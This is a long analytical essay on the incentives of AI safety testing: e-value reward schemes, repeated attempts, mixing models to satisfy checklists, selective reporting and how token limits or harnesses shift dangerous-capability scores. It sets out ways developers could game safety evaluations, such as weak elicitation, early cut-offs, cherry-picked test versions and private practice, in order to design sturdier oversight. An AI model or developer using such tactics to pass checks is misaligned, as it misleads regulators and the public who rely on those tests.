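Bates and colleagues prove that unsafe applicants cannot expect to profit if and only if every reward on offer is C times an e-value. They also prove that these arrangements are the best for a regulator that does not know how many applicants are unsafe and so wants to guard against the worst case. Under any other arrangement, some unsafe applicants would profit from applying, and if nearly all potential applicants were unsafe, the harm from those that got through would outweigh the benefit from the few safe ones.

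The regulator does not need to know R. It can let each applicant propose its own reward scheme and check only that the scheme is C times an e-value. An applicant maximising its expected profit will choose an all-or-nothing test with a false-pass rate of C/R, so applicants with larger markets will choose stricter tests.

All of this requires someone who can cap the reward. The FDA does not cap drug companies' prices or profits. A comparable scheme for AI would need a regulator that could limit a system's sales, or perhaps its number of users, based on its test results.

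### Figures for a frontier developer

Suppose, for illustration, that safety tests cost a frontier developer $10 million and that being believed is worth $10 billion. C/R is then 0.001, so the tests deter the developer of an unsafe system only if they pass at most one such system in a thousand. To be 95% confident that the tests were that accurate, evaluators would have to run them on about 3,000 systems they knew to be unsafe and see every one fail.

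The limit depends heavily on R. The earlier rough estimates of the sales Anthropic might lose from a month's delay were $830 million and $83 million. With the same $10 million test, the highest false-pass rate that would still deter a developer of an unsafe system is 1.2% if R is $830 million and 12% if R is $83 million. A large company with an unsafe system may therefore find it worthwhile to take a test that would deter a small one.

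The regulator could raise the price instead. With a false-pass rate of 5% and $10 billion at stake, the test would have to cost at least $500 million to deter developers of unsafe systems, though the regulator could charge most of that as a fee rather than require more testing. A developer whose safe system had an 80% chance of passing would still expect to gain $7.5 billion. But a developer with less than $625 million at stake would not take the test, even if its system were safe. Singh and colleagues warn that making providers prove compliance may raise the cost of entering the market and favour well-funded companies.

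The model of Bates and colleagues also assumes that the applicant cannot secretly influence the result. An AI developer that runs its own tests can do so through weak elicitation, which makes a dangerous system more likely to pass. If the false-pass rate rose to 60%, as in the earlier example of half-hearted testing, C would have to be at least 60% of R to deter the developer.

### Cheap repeats

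If an unsafe system has a 5% chance of passing a test on each attempt, it has about a 51% chance of passing at least once in fourteen independent attempts (1 − 0.95^14). But if each attempt costs $10 million and a pass is worth $100 million, the developer loses $5 million per attempt on average, so further attempts increase the expected loss.

Repeating a test helps the developer of an unsafe system if the repeats are cheap. A drug company has to recruit new patients for each trial, but an AI developer that has built a test may be able to rerun it overnight. If the first attempt costs $10 million and the next thirteen are free, the developer spends $10 million for a 51% chance of passing at least once. The gamble is worthwhile if a pass is worth more than about $19.5 million. With a single attempt, a pass would have to be worth more than $200 million.

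Suppose, more realistically, that the test costs $10 million to set up and $100,000 per attempt. A safe system with an 80% chance of passing needs 1.25 attempts on average, so its developer spends about $10.1 million to pass. An unsafe system with a 5% chance needs 20 attempts on average, so its developer spends $12 million. The difference is less than $2 million, compared with $187.5 million when every attempt cost $10 million.

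Both developers pay the set-up cost once, so it cancels out:

c_U − c_S = (cost of each attempt) × (1/p_U − 1/p_S)

Passing the test costs an unsafe developer more than a safe one only because of the money that must be spent again after a failure. A $50 million testing programme could therefore cost an unsafe developer little more than a safe one if nearly all the money went on building the tests, which is spent only once.

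Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, reach a similar conclusion about researchers who test several hypotheses in one study. The regulator needs a stricter standard for each hypothesis if the study costs the same however many are tested, but not if the cost rises in proportion to the number. One option is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To hold fourteen attempts to a combined false-pass rate of 5%, the regulator would allow about 0.36% for each.

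The 51% figure also assumes that the attempts are independent. A model that can reliably do something dangerous will probably fail every time, so rerunning the test will achieve little. A borderline model may eventually pass because its answers vary randomly. Its developer could also adjust it slightly between attempts, or submit several different models. Singh and colleagues point out that a known false-pass rate gives providers a reason to train and submit many bad or borderline models whenever the expected reward covers the cost. The problem gets worse if the developer can keep its failures private.

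A regulator can remove the advantage of repeating a test by making every result count. In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) consider applicants that can stop gathering data whenever they like. Under an ordinary pass mark, they could wait for a lucky run and then stop. Chugg and colleagues therefore require that no ineffective applicant can expect to profit, whatever its stopping rule. If the regulator pays the reward at the end, this holds exactly when the reward divided by C is an e-process, a running score that remains an e-value whenever the applicant stops. Bad results usually lower the score, so the applicant cannot simply discard them and start again.

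The regulator can also pay in stages. If the product is ineffective, the probability that the running score ever reaches a given level is at most 1 divided by that level. Suppose an applicant pays $10 million to enter and can earn $50 million if its score reaches 10 and another $500 million if it reaches 100. An ineffective applicant can expect at most $5 million from each payment, or $10 million in total, so it cannot expect to profit.

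The 2024 paper by Bates and colleagues included a version with several rounds, but it required setting the maximum number of rounds in advance. Chugg and colleagues remove that limit. Their version charges applicants only on entry, while the earlier one can charge for each round. Neither version would stop an AI developer from making private practice runs and starting the official record only once it expected to do well.

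### Mixing models to pass a test

A developer may also be able to pass by combining models. Singh and colleagues study a regulator that sees only the outputs of an AI service and offers licences whose value depends on those outputs. The regulator wants perfect screening, in which every compliant provider enters the market and every non-compliant one stays out. They prove that this is possible only if every mixture of non-compliant systems also counts as non-compliant. (There is also a technical requirement that the set of non-compliant systems include its own boundary.)

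In one example, a provider chooses randomly between two non-compliant models. Suppose, for illustration, that a service must be more than 65% accurate for each of two groups of users. One model is 90% accurate for group A and 50% for group B, and the other is the reverse, so both break the rule. A service that uses each model for half of its queries is 70% accurate for both groups, so it complies, although neither model has improved.

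The regulator cannot screen perfectly here, because a licence's expected value to the mixed service is the average of its values to the two models. If the expected value is no more than C for either model, it is no more than C for the mixed service. The regulator must therefore either keep out a service that complies with its rule or make a licence profitable for at least one model that does not.

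Whether the mixed service should pass depends on the harm the rule is meant to prevent. Average accuracy may be all that matters in some uses. But if one of the models gives dangerous advice, sending half the queries to another only halves the number of people who receive that advice.

Singh and colleagues tested the problem in a simulation with three prohibited models. Each produced three possible outputs with probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%, in a different order for each model. Mixing the models equally gave each output a probability of one third. A regulator that compared the mixed service with each prohibited model separately found no match and granted a licence, but a regulator that also prohibited mixtures of those models did not grant one.

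Checklists tend to fail the condition because a system is non-compliant if it fails any item. Mixing two systems that fail different items can often produce a mixture that passes every item, as with the two models in the accuracy example. A safety rule with separate limits for cyberattacks and biological weapons would be such a checklist.

The regulator can treat all such mixtures as non-compliant, but it will then exclude some good systems. For example, a single model that is 80% accurate for both groups complies with the 65% rule. But the regulator would have to exclude it, because a provider could get the same results by mixing a model that scores 100% and 60% with one that scores 60% and 100%. The regulator could instead set a minimum for the average accuracy across the two groups. The condition then holds, because no mixture of services below that minimum can rise above it. But a minimum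 average of 75% would admit a model that scored 100% for one group and only 55% for the other.

### Developers that do not know whether their systems are safe

The deterrence condition assumes that developers know whether their systems are safe. Bates and colleagues concede that drug companies rarely know whether a drug works, though they note that companies have a huge stock of abandoned candidates they might try if the test were lax. An AI developer may be just as uncertain about whether its system is safe.

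Let q be the developer's own estimate of the probability that its system is safe. It then expects to pass with probability q × p_S + (1 − q) × p_U, and it takes the test if:

(q × p_S + (1 − q) × p_U) × R > C

Solving for q gives the lowest confidence at which the test is worth taking:

q > (C/R − p_U) ÷ (p_S − p_U)

In the drug example with $100 million at stake, this is (0.10 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or about 6.7%. A company that is sure its drug doesn't work won't pay for the trial, but one that thinks the drug has a 7% chance of working will.

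Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, use this reasoning to work out what share of approved products could be ineffective. Suppose companies run trials on 1,500 drugs, each with exactly the minimum 1 in 15 chance of working. About 100 of the drugs work, and 80 of those pass, as do 70 of the 1,400 that do not work. So almost 47% of the approved drugs are ineffective, even though the trial satisfies the deterrence condition. Shi and colleagues prove that the share cannot be higher if the companies' estimates are accurate on average.

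Regulators therefore need a lower false-pass rate than the deterrence condition requires. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023), an earlier paper by Bates, Jordan and the same co-authors, recommends a rate of about C/(4R), so that at most 25% of approved products are ineffective. This lowers the acceptable rate from 10% to 2.5% in the drug example, and from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 4,000 in the example of a $10 million AI test with $10 billion at stake.

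When R is that large, the price deters almost no developers. Even if every unsafe system failed, a developer would take the test if it thought its system had more than a 1 in 800 chance of being safe (0.001 ÷ 0.80). Its willingness to pay $10 million is therefore very weak evidence that it believes its system is safe.

These calculations assume that the developer cares only about its average profit. Shi and colleagues find that a risk-averse company needs more confidence before it will apply. Bates and colleagues show that the deterrence condition still keeps out risk-averse companies that know their products are bad. However, some risk-averse companies with good products may stay away too.

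The price deters developers that expect to fail, but not those that wrongly believe their systems are safe. Suppose 200 developers are all sincerely 90% confident that their systems are safe, but only 100 are right. All of them pay for the $10 million test, so paying doesn't distinguish the safe systems from the unsafe ones. If 80% of safe systems and 5% of unsafe ones pass, then 80 safe systems and 5 unsafe ones pass, and the test's accuracy alone raises a reader's confidence in a system that passed from 50% to 94%.

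Even 94% may be too high. A developer that wrongly believes its system is safe has probably seen it pass the company's own tests, and an official test that uses similar methods may miss the same problem. If such systems pass half the time instead of 5% of the time, 50 unsafe systems pass along with the 80 safe ones. A system that passes is then only about 62% likely to be safe, even though every developer paid the full price and believed its system was safe.

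## Withheld tests and selective reporting

A developer that runs its own tests can mislead readers without publishing anything false, by reporting only the tests that went well. Suppose the developer cannot lie, perhaps because anyone could check a published result, and can only choose what to leave out. Economists have studied this case since about 1980, and they first concluded that, under certain conditions, the developer gains nothing by withholding results.

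### How a sceptical reader forces disclosure

Sanchirico associates the argument with a 1986 paper by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts and illustrates it with an example. A man knows that a number between one and ten is three, and he wants a listener to think it is as high as possible. He can give a range instead of the exact number, but the range must include three, so he may say "between two and five" but not "between five and eight". The listener announces that she will assume the lowest number in whatever range she hears. His best option is a range that starts at three, so she learns the number.

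No announcement is necessary if the listener can work out why someone would be vague. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller offering a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples, which buyers know he has counted. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. Grossman chose a seller with no competitors and no repeat customers because such a seller has the most to gain from hiding bad news. Milgrom published a similar result the same year.

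The same reasoning works in steps when there are many developers. Suppose their systems have safety scores from 1 to 10, all equally common. If nobody published a score, readers would assume the average, 5.5, so every developer with a 6 or more would gain by publishing. The silent developers would then average 3, so those with a 4 or 5 would publish too. That would lower the silent average to 2, and developers with a 3 would publish, followed by those with a 2. Only developers with the lowest score would have no reason to publish, and readers would infer that score from their silence. Economists call this unravelling.

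### When silence pays

Unravelling needs four things:

- claims that readers can check
- readers who know that the evidence exists
- disclosure that costs almost nothing
- readers who assume the worst about whatever a developer leaves out

If any of these is missing, some developers can do better by staying silent.

The first condition fails when a claim is too vague to check. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's boast that he is the best ulcer specialist in the world. A pass rate on a named test, reported with all the settings, is like the diamond's weight. A statement that testers found "no serious concerns" is closer to the doctor's boast. It is as uninformative as any other claim that can be made whether or not it is true, such as the answer "ten" from a man who could lie in Sanchirico's example.

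Readers may also not know whether a developer has any results to hide. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect the share price but not the firm's future earnings. One explanation is that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news.

Developers can hide bad results more easily when silence often has an innocent explanation, such as not having run the test. Suppose 100 developers have tested their systems, with ten at each score from 1 to 10, and another 100 haven't. The untested systems would average 5.5 if tested. If the 40 developers with scores of 1 to 4 also stay silent, the whole silent group averages about 4.6, so a developer with a 4 does better by hiding its result, while one with a 5 does better by publishing. If only ten systems were untested, developers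 with a 3 or 4 would publish as well, and only those with a 1 or 2 would hide.

Disclosure can also be expensive. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) describes a 1983 model by Robert Verrecchia in which a manager pays a fixed cost to disclose. The higher the cost, the better the news has to be before the manager will release it. On the ten-point scale, suppose publishing costs a developer the equivalent of 2 points. Developers with a 6 or more publish, and the rest, who average 3, stay silent. A developer with a 5 would be left with 3 after the cost, no better than staying silent. If the cost rises to 3 points, only developers with an 8 or more publish.

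AI developers can have legitimate reasons to withhold test results. A detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon might be useful to an attacker, and a description of test methods might help a competitor. But a developer can also give these reasons when it is withholding results because they were bad.

The last condition concerns how readers actually think. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested this with a laboratory game. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it, but could not lie about it. A receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more for higher guesses, and receivers earned more for more accurate ones. In theory, senders should reveal every number except perhaps 1, and receivers should treat silence as a 1.

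Senders almost always revealed the highest numbers but sometimes withheld middling ones. This was the right strategy because receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing. Jin and colleagues asked senders to predict receivers' guesses, and the predictions were accurate on average. Receivers improved when they learned the true number immediately after every round, but much more slowly when they got only overall statistics. When they got only these statistics and everyone kept the same role throughout, the improvement was not statistically significant.

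Readers of AI safety reports seldom get feedback that would help them judge what a missing test means. A customer may never learn what the test would have found, and a serious accident could come years after the report. Specialists who know which tests to expect are probably the most likely to assume the worst when one is missing.

Jin and colleagues also describe research on other reasons sellers stay silent. A seller may avoid collecting data so that nobody can later demand the data. The seller may even withhold a good result, because publishing it would make silence about a later bad result harder to explain. A rule that forces developers to publish whatever they find may therefore lead some of them to test less thoroughly.

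### Choosing the best of ten tests

A developer with many test results can publish the good ones and withhold the bad ones. Suppose that 90% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones pass a test. If a developer runs the test once and publishes the result either way, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.20 = 4.5. But the developer may instead run ten reasonable versions of the test, with different tasks or scoring rules, and publish only the best result.

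If a system's results on the versions are independent, the developer of an unsafe system has a pass to publish about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8^10), while the developer of a safe system almost always has one. With k versions, the likelihood ratio of a published pass is:

(1 − (1 − p_S)^k) ÷ (1 − (1 − p_U)^k)

| Versions run | Safe developer has a pass to show | Unsafe developer has a pass to show | Likelihood ratio | Reader's confidence, starting from 50% |
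|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 82% |
| 2 | 99% | 36% | 2.75 | 73% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 49% | 2.0 | 67% |
| 5 | Almost 100% | 67% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 89% | 1.1 | 53% |

If each version costs $5 million, the developer has spent $50 million on evidence that barely changes a reader's mind. One $5 million test, published whatever the result, would have been far more informative, because the other $45 million only gave the developer more results to choose from.

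A developer would benefit from finding the version its system passes even if each version gave the same result every time, whereas repeating one test helps only if its results vary by chance. This selection weakens the evidence less if the versions resemble each other. If every system either passes all ten or fails all ten, they amount to a single test and the ratio stays at 4.5.

Readers usually don't know how many versions of a test a developer ran. If half of all developers ran one version and half ran ten, the average chance of a reported pass is 95% for a safe system and about 55% for an unsafe one, a ratio of 1.7. An honest developer that ran only one version therefore gets less credit than it deserves, because readers can't tell it apart from developers that ran ten.

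### Why an accurate test may attract fewer takers

Developers can also decline a test altogether. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, prove that, under their conditions, a more informative voluntary test attracts fewer takers, although one might expect it to attract more developers with good systems.

In their model, a developer has only a private impression of how good its product is. It decides whether to pay for a test whose result will be public. Its earnings then rise with readers' opinion of the product, rather than being a fixed gain R for passing.

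An invented example with two extreme tests shows the effect. Suppose developers' estimates of the chance that their own systems are safe are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Suppose also that each percentage point of readers' confidence is worth $1 million to a developer and that a test costs $30 million.

If the test reveals nothing, every developer takes it. Readers remain 50% confident in every system, so each developer receives $50 million and keeps $20 million after paying for the test. A developer that refused would get nothing, because readers would assume its system was unsafe.

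If the test is perfect, a developer that is 60% sure its system is safe expects to receive $60 million, or $30 million after paying for the test. If it declines the test, readers place it among the developers whose estimates are between 0% and 60%. Their average is 30%, so it also gets $30 million. Only the 40% of developers that are more than 60% sure will therefore take the test.

The number of applicants falls because developers that were only just willing to apply drop out. When such a developer applies, readers group it with more confident applicants and rate its system more highly than the developer does. An accurate test tends to correct that impression, which makes applying less attractive.

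The proof assumes that better private impressions and better test results both indicate better quality, and the comparison holds the price of the test fixed. Several stable patterns of behaviour may exist, and the result applies to those with the most and the fewest takers. It can reverse for unstable patterns, which a small change would disrupt.

A test's popularity is therefore a poor guide to its quality. In the example, every developer supports the useless test, while the perfect test identifies every safe system among the 40% that take it. A regulator that judged a voluntary scheme by how many companies joined might weaken it. But if readers need to know about every system, low participation is a real loss, and making the test compulsory removes the problem.

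In a 1990 model by Verrecchia, which Richardson also describes, more precise information makes a manager more willing to disclose because withholding it does more harm to the firm. Kartik and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion because they consider someone deciding whether to take a test before knowing the result, whereas Verrecchia's manager already has the information. Greater accuracy can thus discourage a developer from taking an outside test and encourage it to publish results it already has.

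### What happened with drug trials

In medicine, companies have long paid for tests of their own products. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) examined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by who paid for them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable results on effectiveness, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. If 50 of 100 other studies found that a treatment worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would.

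The sponsored studies scored no worse on the usual measures of quality, and they did better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment). A reader who checked each study separately would therefore have missed much of the difference. Withheld results are one possible cause, but a company can also compare its drug with a weak alternative, or sponsor trials mainly of drugs that already look promising. The review supports discounting a sponsor's favourable result, but not ignoring it.

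Clinical trial registration directly counters selective reporting. Researchers enter a trial in a public register before it starts and state the main outcome they will measure. The US register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, and in 2005 leading medical journals began requiring advance registration for publication.

Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin studied 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%). Registering the main outcome in advance prevents researchers from searching through others for one that improved. But registration may explain only part of the fall, because other things changed over the same period, including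 the ordinary care that comparison groups received. The trials were also publicly funded, and their researchers usually had less money at stake than a manufacturer would.

### What AI developers report

The best-known case of selective reporting in AI concerned popularity rather than safety. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh, Yiyang Nan and others, reported that Meta privately tested 27 model variants there before releasing Llama 4. Developers could choose which variants to make public.

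Even variants of equal quality get different scores by chance. If 27 of them had the same true score and each measurement was typically off by 10 points, the highest-scoring one would appear about 20 points better than it was. Variants can also differ in ways that matter to voters but not to other users. Meta publicised the second-place score of an experimental Llama 4 variant tuned for conversation. When the version that Meta had released went on the leaderboard, it came 32nd.

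The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and they tightened their rules. But they disputed parts of the later study and argued that it was not unfair to let one developer submit more variants than another. That may be a reasonable answer to a rival developer, but readers of the scores still need to know how many variants each developer tried.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, examines whether published AI results contain enough detail for anyone to check them. It covers about 102,000 reported results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, standard tests that developers use to compare models. The results were grouped into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring measure, and 96.5% of these lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For example, 93.9% did not give the temperature, which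 controls how much a model's answers vary at random. For tests in which a model carries out a task over many steps, every record lacked the plan and limits of the evaluation.

On 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outside evaluators had reported, the outside evaluators filled in an average of 16.6% of the basic fields, while developers filled in 0.0%. Developers choosing tests that are harder to describe cannot explain the gap, because both groups reported on the same models and benchmarks. Developers may have recorded the settings internally, or mentioned them somewhere that the collection missed.

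Independent checks were also rare, as 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party. Several organisations had reported the same measure in 181 groups of results, and in 94 of these groups, scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Some of that disagreement may come from chance or from different test settings, but readers cannot tell which without knowing the settings. Reliance on developers alone was much less common for safety benchmarks (0.8%) than for tests of multi-step tasks (15.1%).

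The study suggests that the first condition for unravelling, that claims can be checked, often isn't met. It does not measure how many bad results developers withheld, and a missing setting does not necessarily mean that a developer hid a failure. The study also covers mostly public benchmarks, while developers run many of their most sensitive safety tests privately, and outsiders know even less about which of those tests exist.

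### Registering tests, reporting every run and fixing the format

If a developer registers its tests in advance, readers know which results to expect and can treat a missing one as bad news. The registration would have to name the model version, the test, how much effort testers will put into elicitation and the result that counts as a pass. This is still far from normal practice. The reporting format used by Reuel and colleagues has a field for a link to an advance registration, and that field was empty for every benchmark.

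A developer can still get around a register by practising in private. Suppose it tries all ten versions in the earlier example, finds one that its system passes and registers only that one. The register looks complete, but a pass again has a ratio of about 1.1. If someone else draws the version at random after the developer has finished preparing, and publishes the result whatever it is, the ratio returns to 4.5. The developer must therefore have either no control over which test is used or no way to practise on it.

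Registration can backfire when testing is voluntary. Whitmeyer and Zhang compare a sender who gathers evidence visibly with one who gathers it in secret, and find that the receiver never does better when the gathering is visible. The sender in their model would like to commit to not investigating. Visibility makes that commitment possible, and the receiver then learns nothing. A sender who can investigate secretly may do so in the hope of finding and certifying something good, and the receiver benefits from what the sender reveals. For AI, this is a reason to combine registration with a duty to run certain tests.

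The ten versions would be much more useful if the developer reported every run. A safe system passes nine on average and an unsafe one passes two. If readers required at least six passes, about 99.8% of safe systems would meet that standard but only 0.6% of unsafe ones, a ratio of more than 150. Reporting only the best result gives a ratio of 1.1, even though the developer runs the same tests and they cost the same. An improvement this large again assumes that the versions are independent.

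Readers would have to tolerate some failures for this to work. A safe system has a 35% chance of passing all ten versions, so a customer or newspaper that treated any failure as a scandal would condemn about two-thirds of safe systems. Their developers would have a good reason to hide failures. A run would also need a clear definition, since developers could otherwise call a failed test a practice session or stop it before it finished. Outsiders could check the count only with access to the developer's records.

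A fixed reporting format takes less effort. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on problems with evaluation reports and proposes a short standard summary. The summary lists each ability tested, the benchmark, the scoring measure and how the testers prompted the model, with separate sections for safety results and outside risk assessments. The paper also recommends that developers publish a procedure for challenging claims, with a named team to reply and a timetable.

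Such a format makes omissions visible. In Dhar and colleagues' summary for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, the sections for safety and outside assessments were both blank. The summary for another small model, OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct, contained one safety result and no outside assessment. A blank doesn't prove that anyone hid a bad result, but it prompts even an inexperienced reader to ask why nothing is there, which the receivers in the laboratory game often failed to do.

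A developer can complete a reporting form and still select which results to include. If it ran ten versions of a safety test, it could report only the one its system passed, and nothing on the form would show the other nine. The form would also have to require the number of versions run and the result of each. Even then, it would reveal omissions only in the areas its designers thought to include.

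## What safety evaluations cost developers of safe and of unsafe systems

A developer that registers its tests and reports every run still decides how much effort to put into them. More effort makes a test more expensive and can change its result. Developers rely mainly on four kinds of safety evaluation: tests for dangerous capabilities, attacks on safeguards against misuse, trials of how much a model helps novices, and tests of the model's own conduct. In each, the developer of an unsafe system may be able to get a favourable result for less than a careful developer spends on a safe one.

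### Dangerous-capability tests

A dangerous-capability test usually supports an inability claim, meaning a claim that a system is safe because it cannot do a specified dangerous thing. A low score is therefore the favourable result.

Running such a test is cheap by the standards of a frontier developer. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives prices for tests of general ability, which work in much the same way. One run of PaperBench, in which a model tries to reproduce published research, costs about $9,500. An academic project spent about $40,000 running nine models through nine benchmarks, and running everything eight times would have cost about $320,000. Writing the questions can cost more than running them. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, estimates the cost at $0.4 million for a well-known set of virology questions and $2.9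 million for a broader set of biology questions.

The simplest way to get a low score is to stop the model early. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular measured the effect on hacking tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models could use up to 50 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, the models succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million.

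Suppose a developer plans 1,000 attempts and will call its model harmless if fewer than 20% succeed. The table follows AISI's example and its rough finding that each doubling of the token limit adds the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Costs are assumed to rise in proportion to the token limit.

| Token limit per attempt | Computing bill | Dangerous model's success rate | Verdict |
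|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $400 | 5% | Harmless |
| 10 million | $2,000 | About 17% | Harmless |
| 50 million | $10,000 | 30% | Dangerous |

A harmless model stays below 20% at every token limit. Its developer might spend $10,000 to rule out the danger, while the developer of the dangerous model gets the same verdict for $400. The safe developer's cost, c_S, is then higher than the unsafe developer's cost, c_U, so no value of R can satisfy c_S < R < c_U. If readers cannot see the token limit, the careful developer gains nothing by spending the extra $9,600. Both developers may then choose the $400 test, and because both models pass it, the likelihood ratio is 1.

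Thorough elicitation can only reveal more ability, so a developer claiming that its model lacks an ability has a reason to avoid it. That changes if readers can confirm that every developer used the 50-million-token limit. Suppose 90% of harmless models and 5% of dangerous ones pass the thorough test. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 18 and costs on average about $11,000 for a harmless model and $200,000 for a dangerous one. Neither sum would deter a developer with $83 million at stake, so the deterrence condition still fails. Readers learn from a pass because the test is accurate, and the spending helps only if it pays for effort that someone can check.

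Some of that effort is easy to disclose. AISI asks evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, time and spending, which some organisations do, but not consistently. AISI's later article, *More compute, more capability*, recommends publishing a curve of scores at different budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Once the curve has levelled off, a larger budget alone would probably not raise the score.

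Token limits matter more for newer models. AISI measures the length of a hacking task by how long a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the strongest models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the hardest ones first. One simulated attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

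Outside testers face the same problem even when they have nothing to gain from a low score. AISI gave Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, up to 100 million tokens in simulated attacks on computer networks, and its performance was still improving at the limit. On a set of healthcare questions, however, the performance of every model AISI tried levelled off within AISI's usual budget, and results from METR suggest that larger budgets may not help on all software tasks.

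Further training or better tools might still raise a model's score after its curve has levelled off, so a plateau doesn't prove that the model can't do the task. Testers could remove the model's safety training before the test, or train it specifically for the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart think task-specific training might work for known kinds of attack, but testers have no examples to train on if the danger is an attack that no human has thought of.

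Readers also need to know which score would have counted against the system. AI Lab Watch's 2025 commentary *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* objects that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic often didn't specify this. For example, OpenAI reported that its o3 model matched or beat experts on several biology tests, but did not explain why it still thought the model fell short of its danger threshold. A developer that sets no limit in advance can call almost any score favourable. A 2025 comparison of developers' reports with a published standard, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, also recommends more openness where reporting is still limited.

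### How much the set-up can change a score

*Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR work in which, on certain tasks, differences in elicitation changed results much more than switching model versions did.

AI Lab Watch gives an example from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for its model Claude Sonnet 3.6, whereas METR had obtained 0.51 on the same subset of tasks. The next version of the model scored 0.24 in Anthropic's tests, so the gap between the two testers was ten times as large as the gap between the two models. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. AI Lab Watch suspects that Anthropic's score was lower because its elicitation was weaker, but accepts that there may have been a good explanation.

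Google DeepMind first reported that a model scored about 0.15 on an AI research test, with one attempt at each task. It later recalculated the score to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. Both scores can be accurate, but someone who wants to misuse a model can usually try more than once.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the non-profit ARC Prize, tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games, so it measures general ability and not a dangerous one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness (the software around the model) and 38.3% with OpenAI's own. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew long. OpenAI's harness kept the reasoning and summarised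 the record instead, as OpenAI does in its products.

Here the developer got the higher score. OpenAI investigated because the low score was puzzling and because a low score on an intelligence test is bad for business. A developer has less reason to look for a mistake in the set-up when a model scores low on a test of weapons knowledge, since that result is good for business. A fault that engineers could find in a few days might therefore go unnoticed when the result is welcome.

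In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing long tasks. ARC Prize published both scores on the same day. The lowest score was 17.5%, with the Standard harness and reasoning effort set to "low".

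| ARC-AGI-3 set-up for GPT-6 Astra | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harness, low reasoning effort | 17.5% | $38,166 |
| Standard harness, maximum reasoning effort | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| Harness with OpenAI's features, high reasoning effort | 99.9% | $18,817 |

ARC Prize had good reason to use both harnesses, since a uniform harness makes comparisons between companies fairer. But if this had been a test for a dangerous ability, with a safety limit of 70%, a developer could have published the 62.7% result, cited a respected outside harness and truthfully said the model scored below the limit. For safety, the 99.9% score matters more, because users can have those features too.

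The most expensive of these three runs also produced the lowest score. A developer could therefore show an auditor a large bill and still have tested badly. Hugging Face also found no connection between cost and score in tests of web browsing, where one combination of model and software cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while another cost $171 and scored 42%. A reader checking a developer's effort needs the settings and the record of what the model did, as well as the amount spent.

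### Attacks on misuse safeguards

A model may be able to help with a crime but refuse. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block harmful answers. In red-teaming, people or programs attack these safeguards by trying to get prohibited help, and the result is favourable if these attempts fail.

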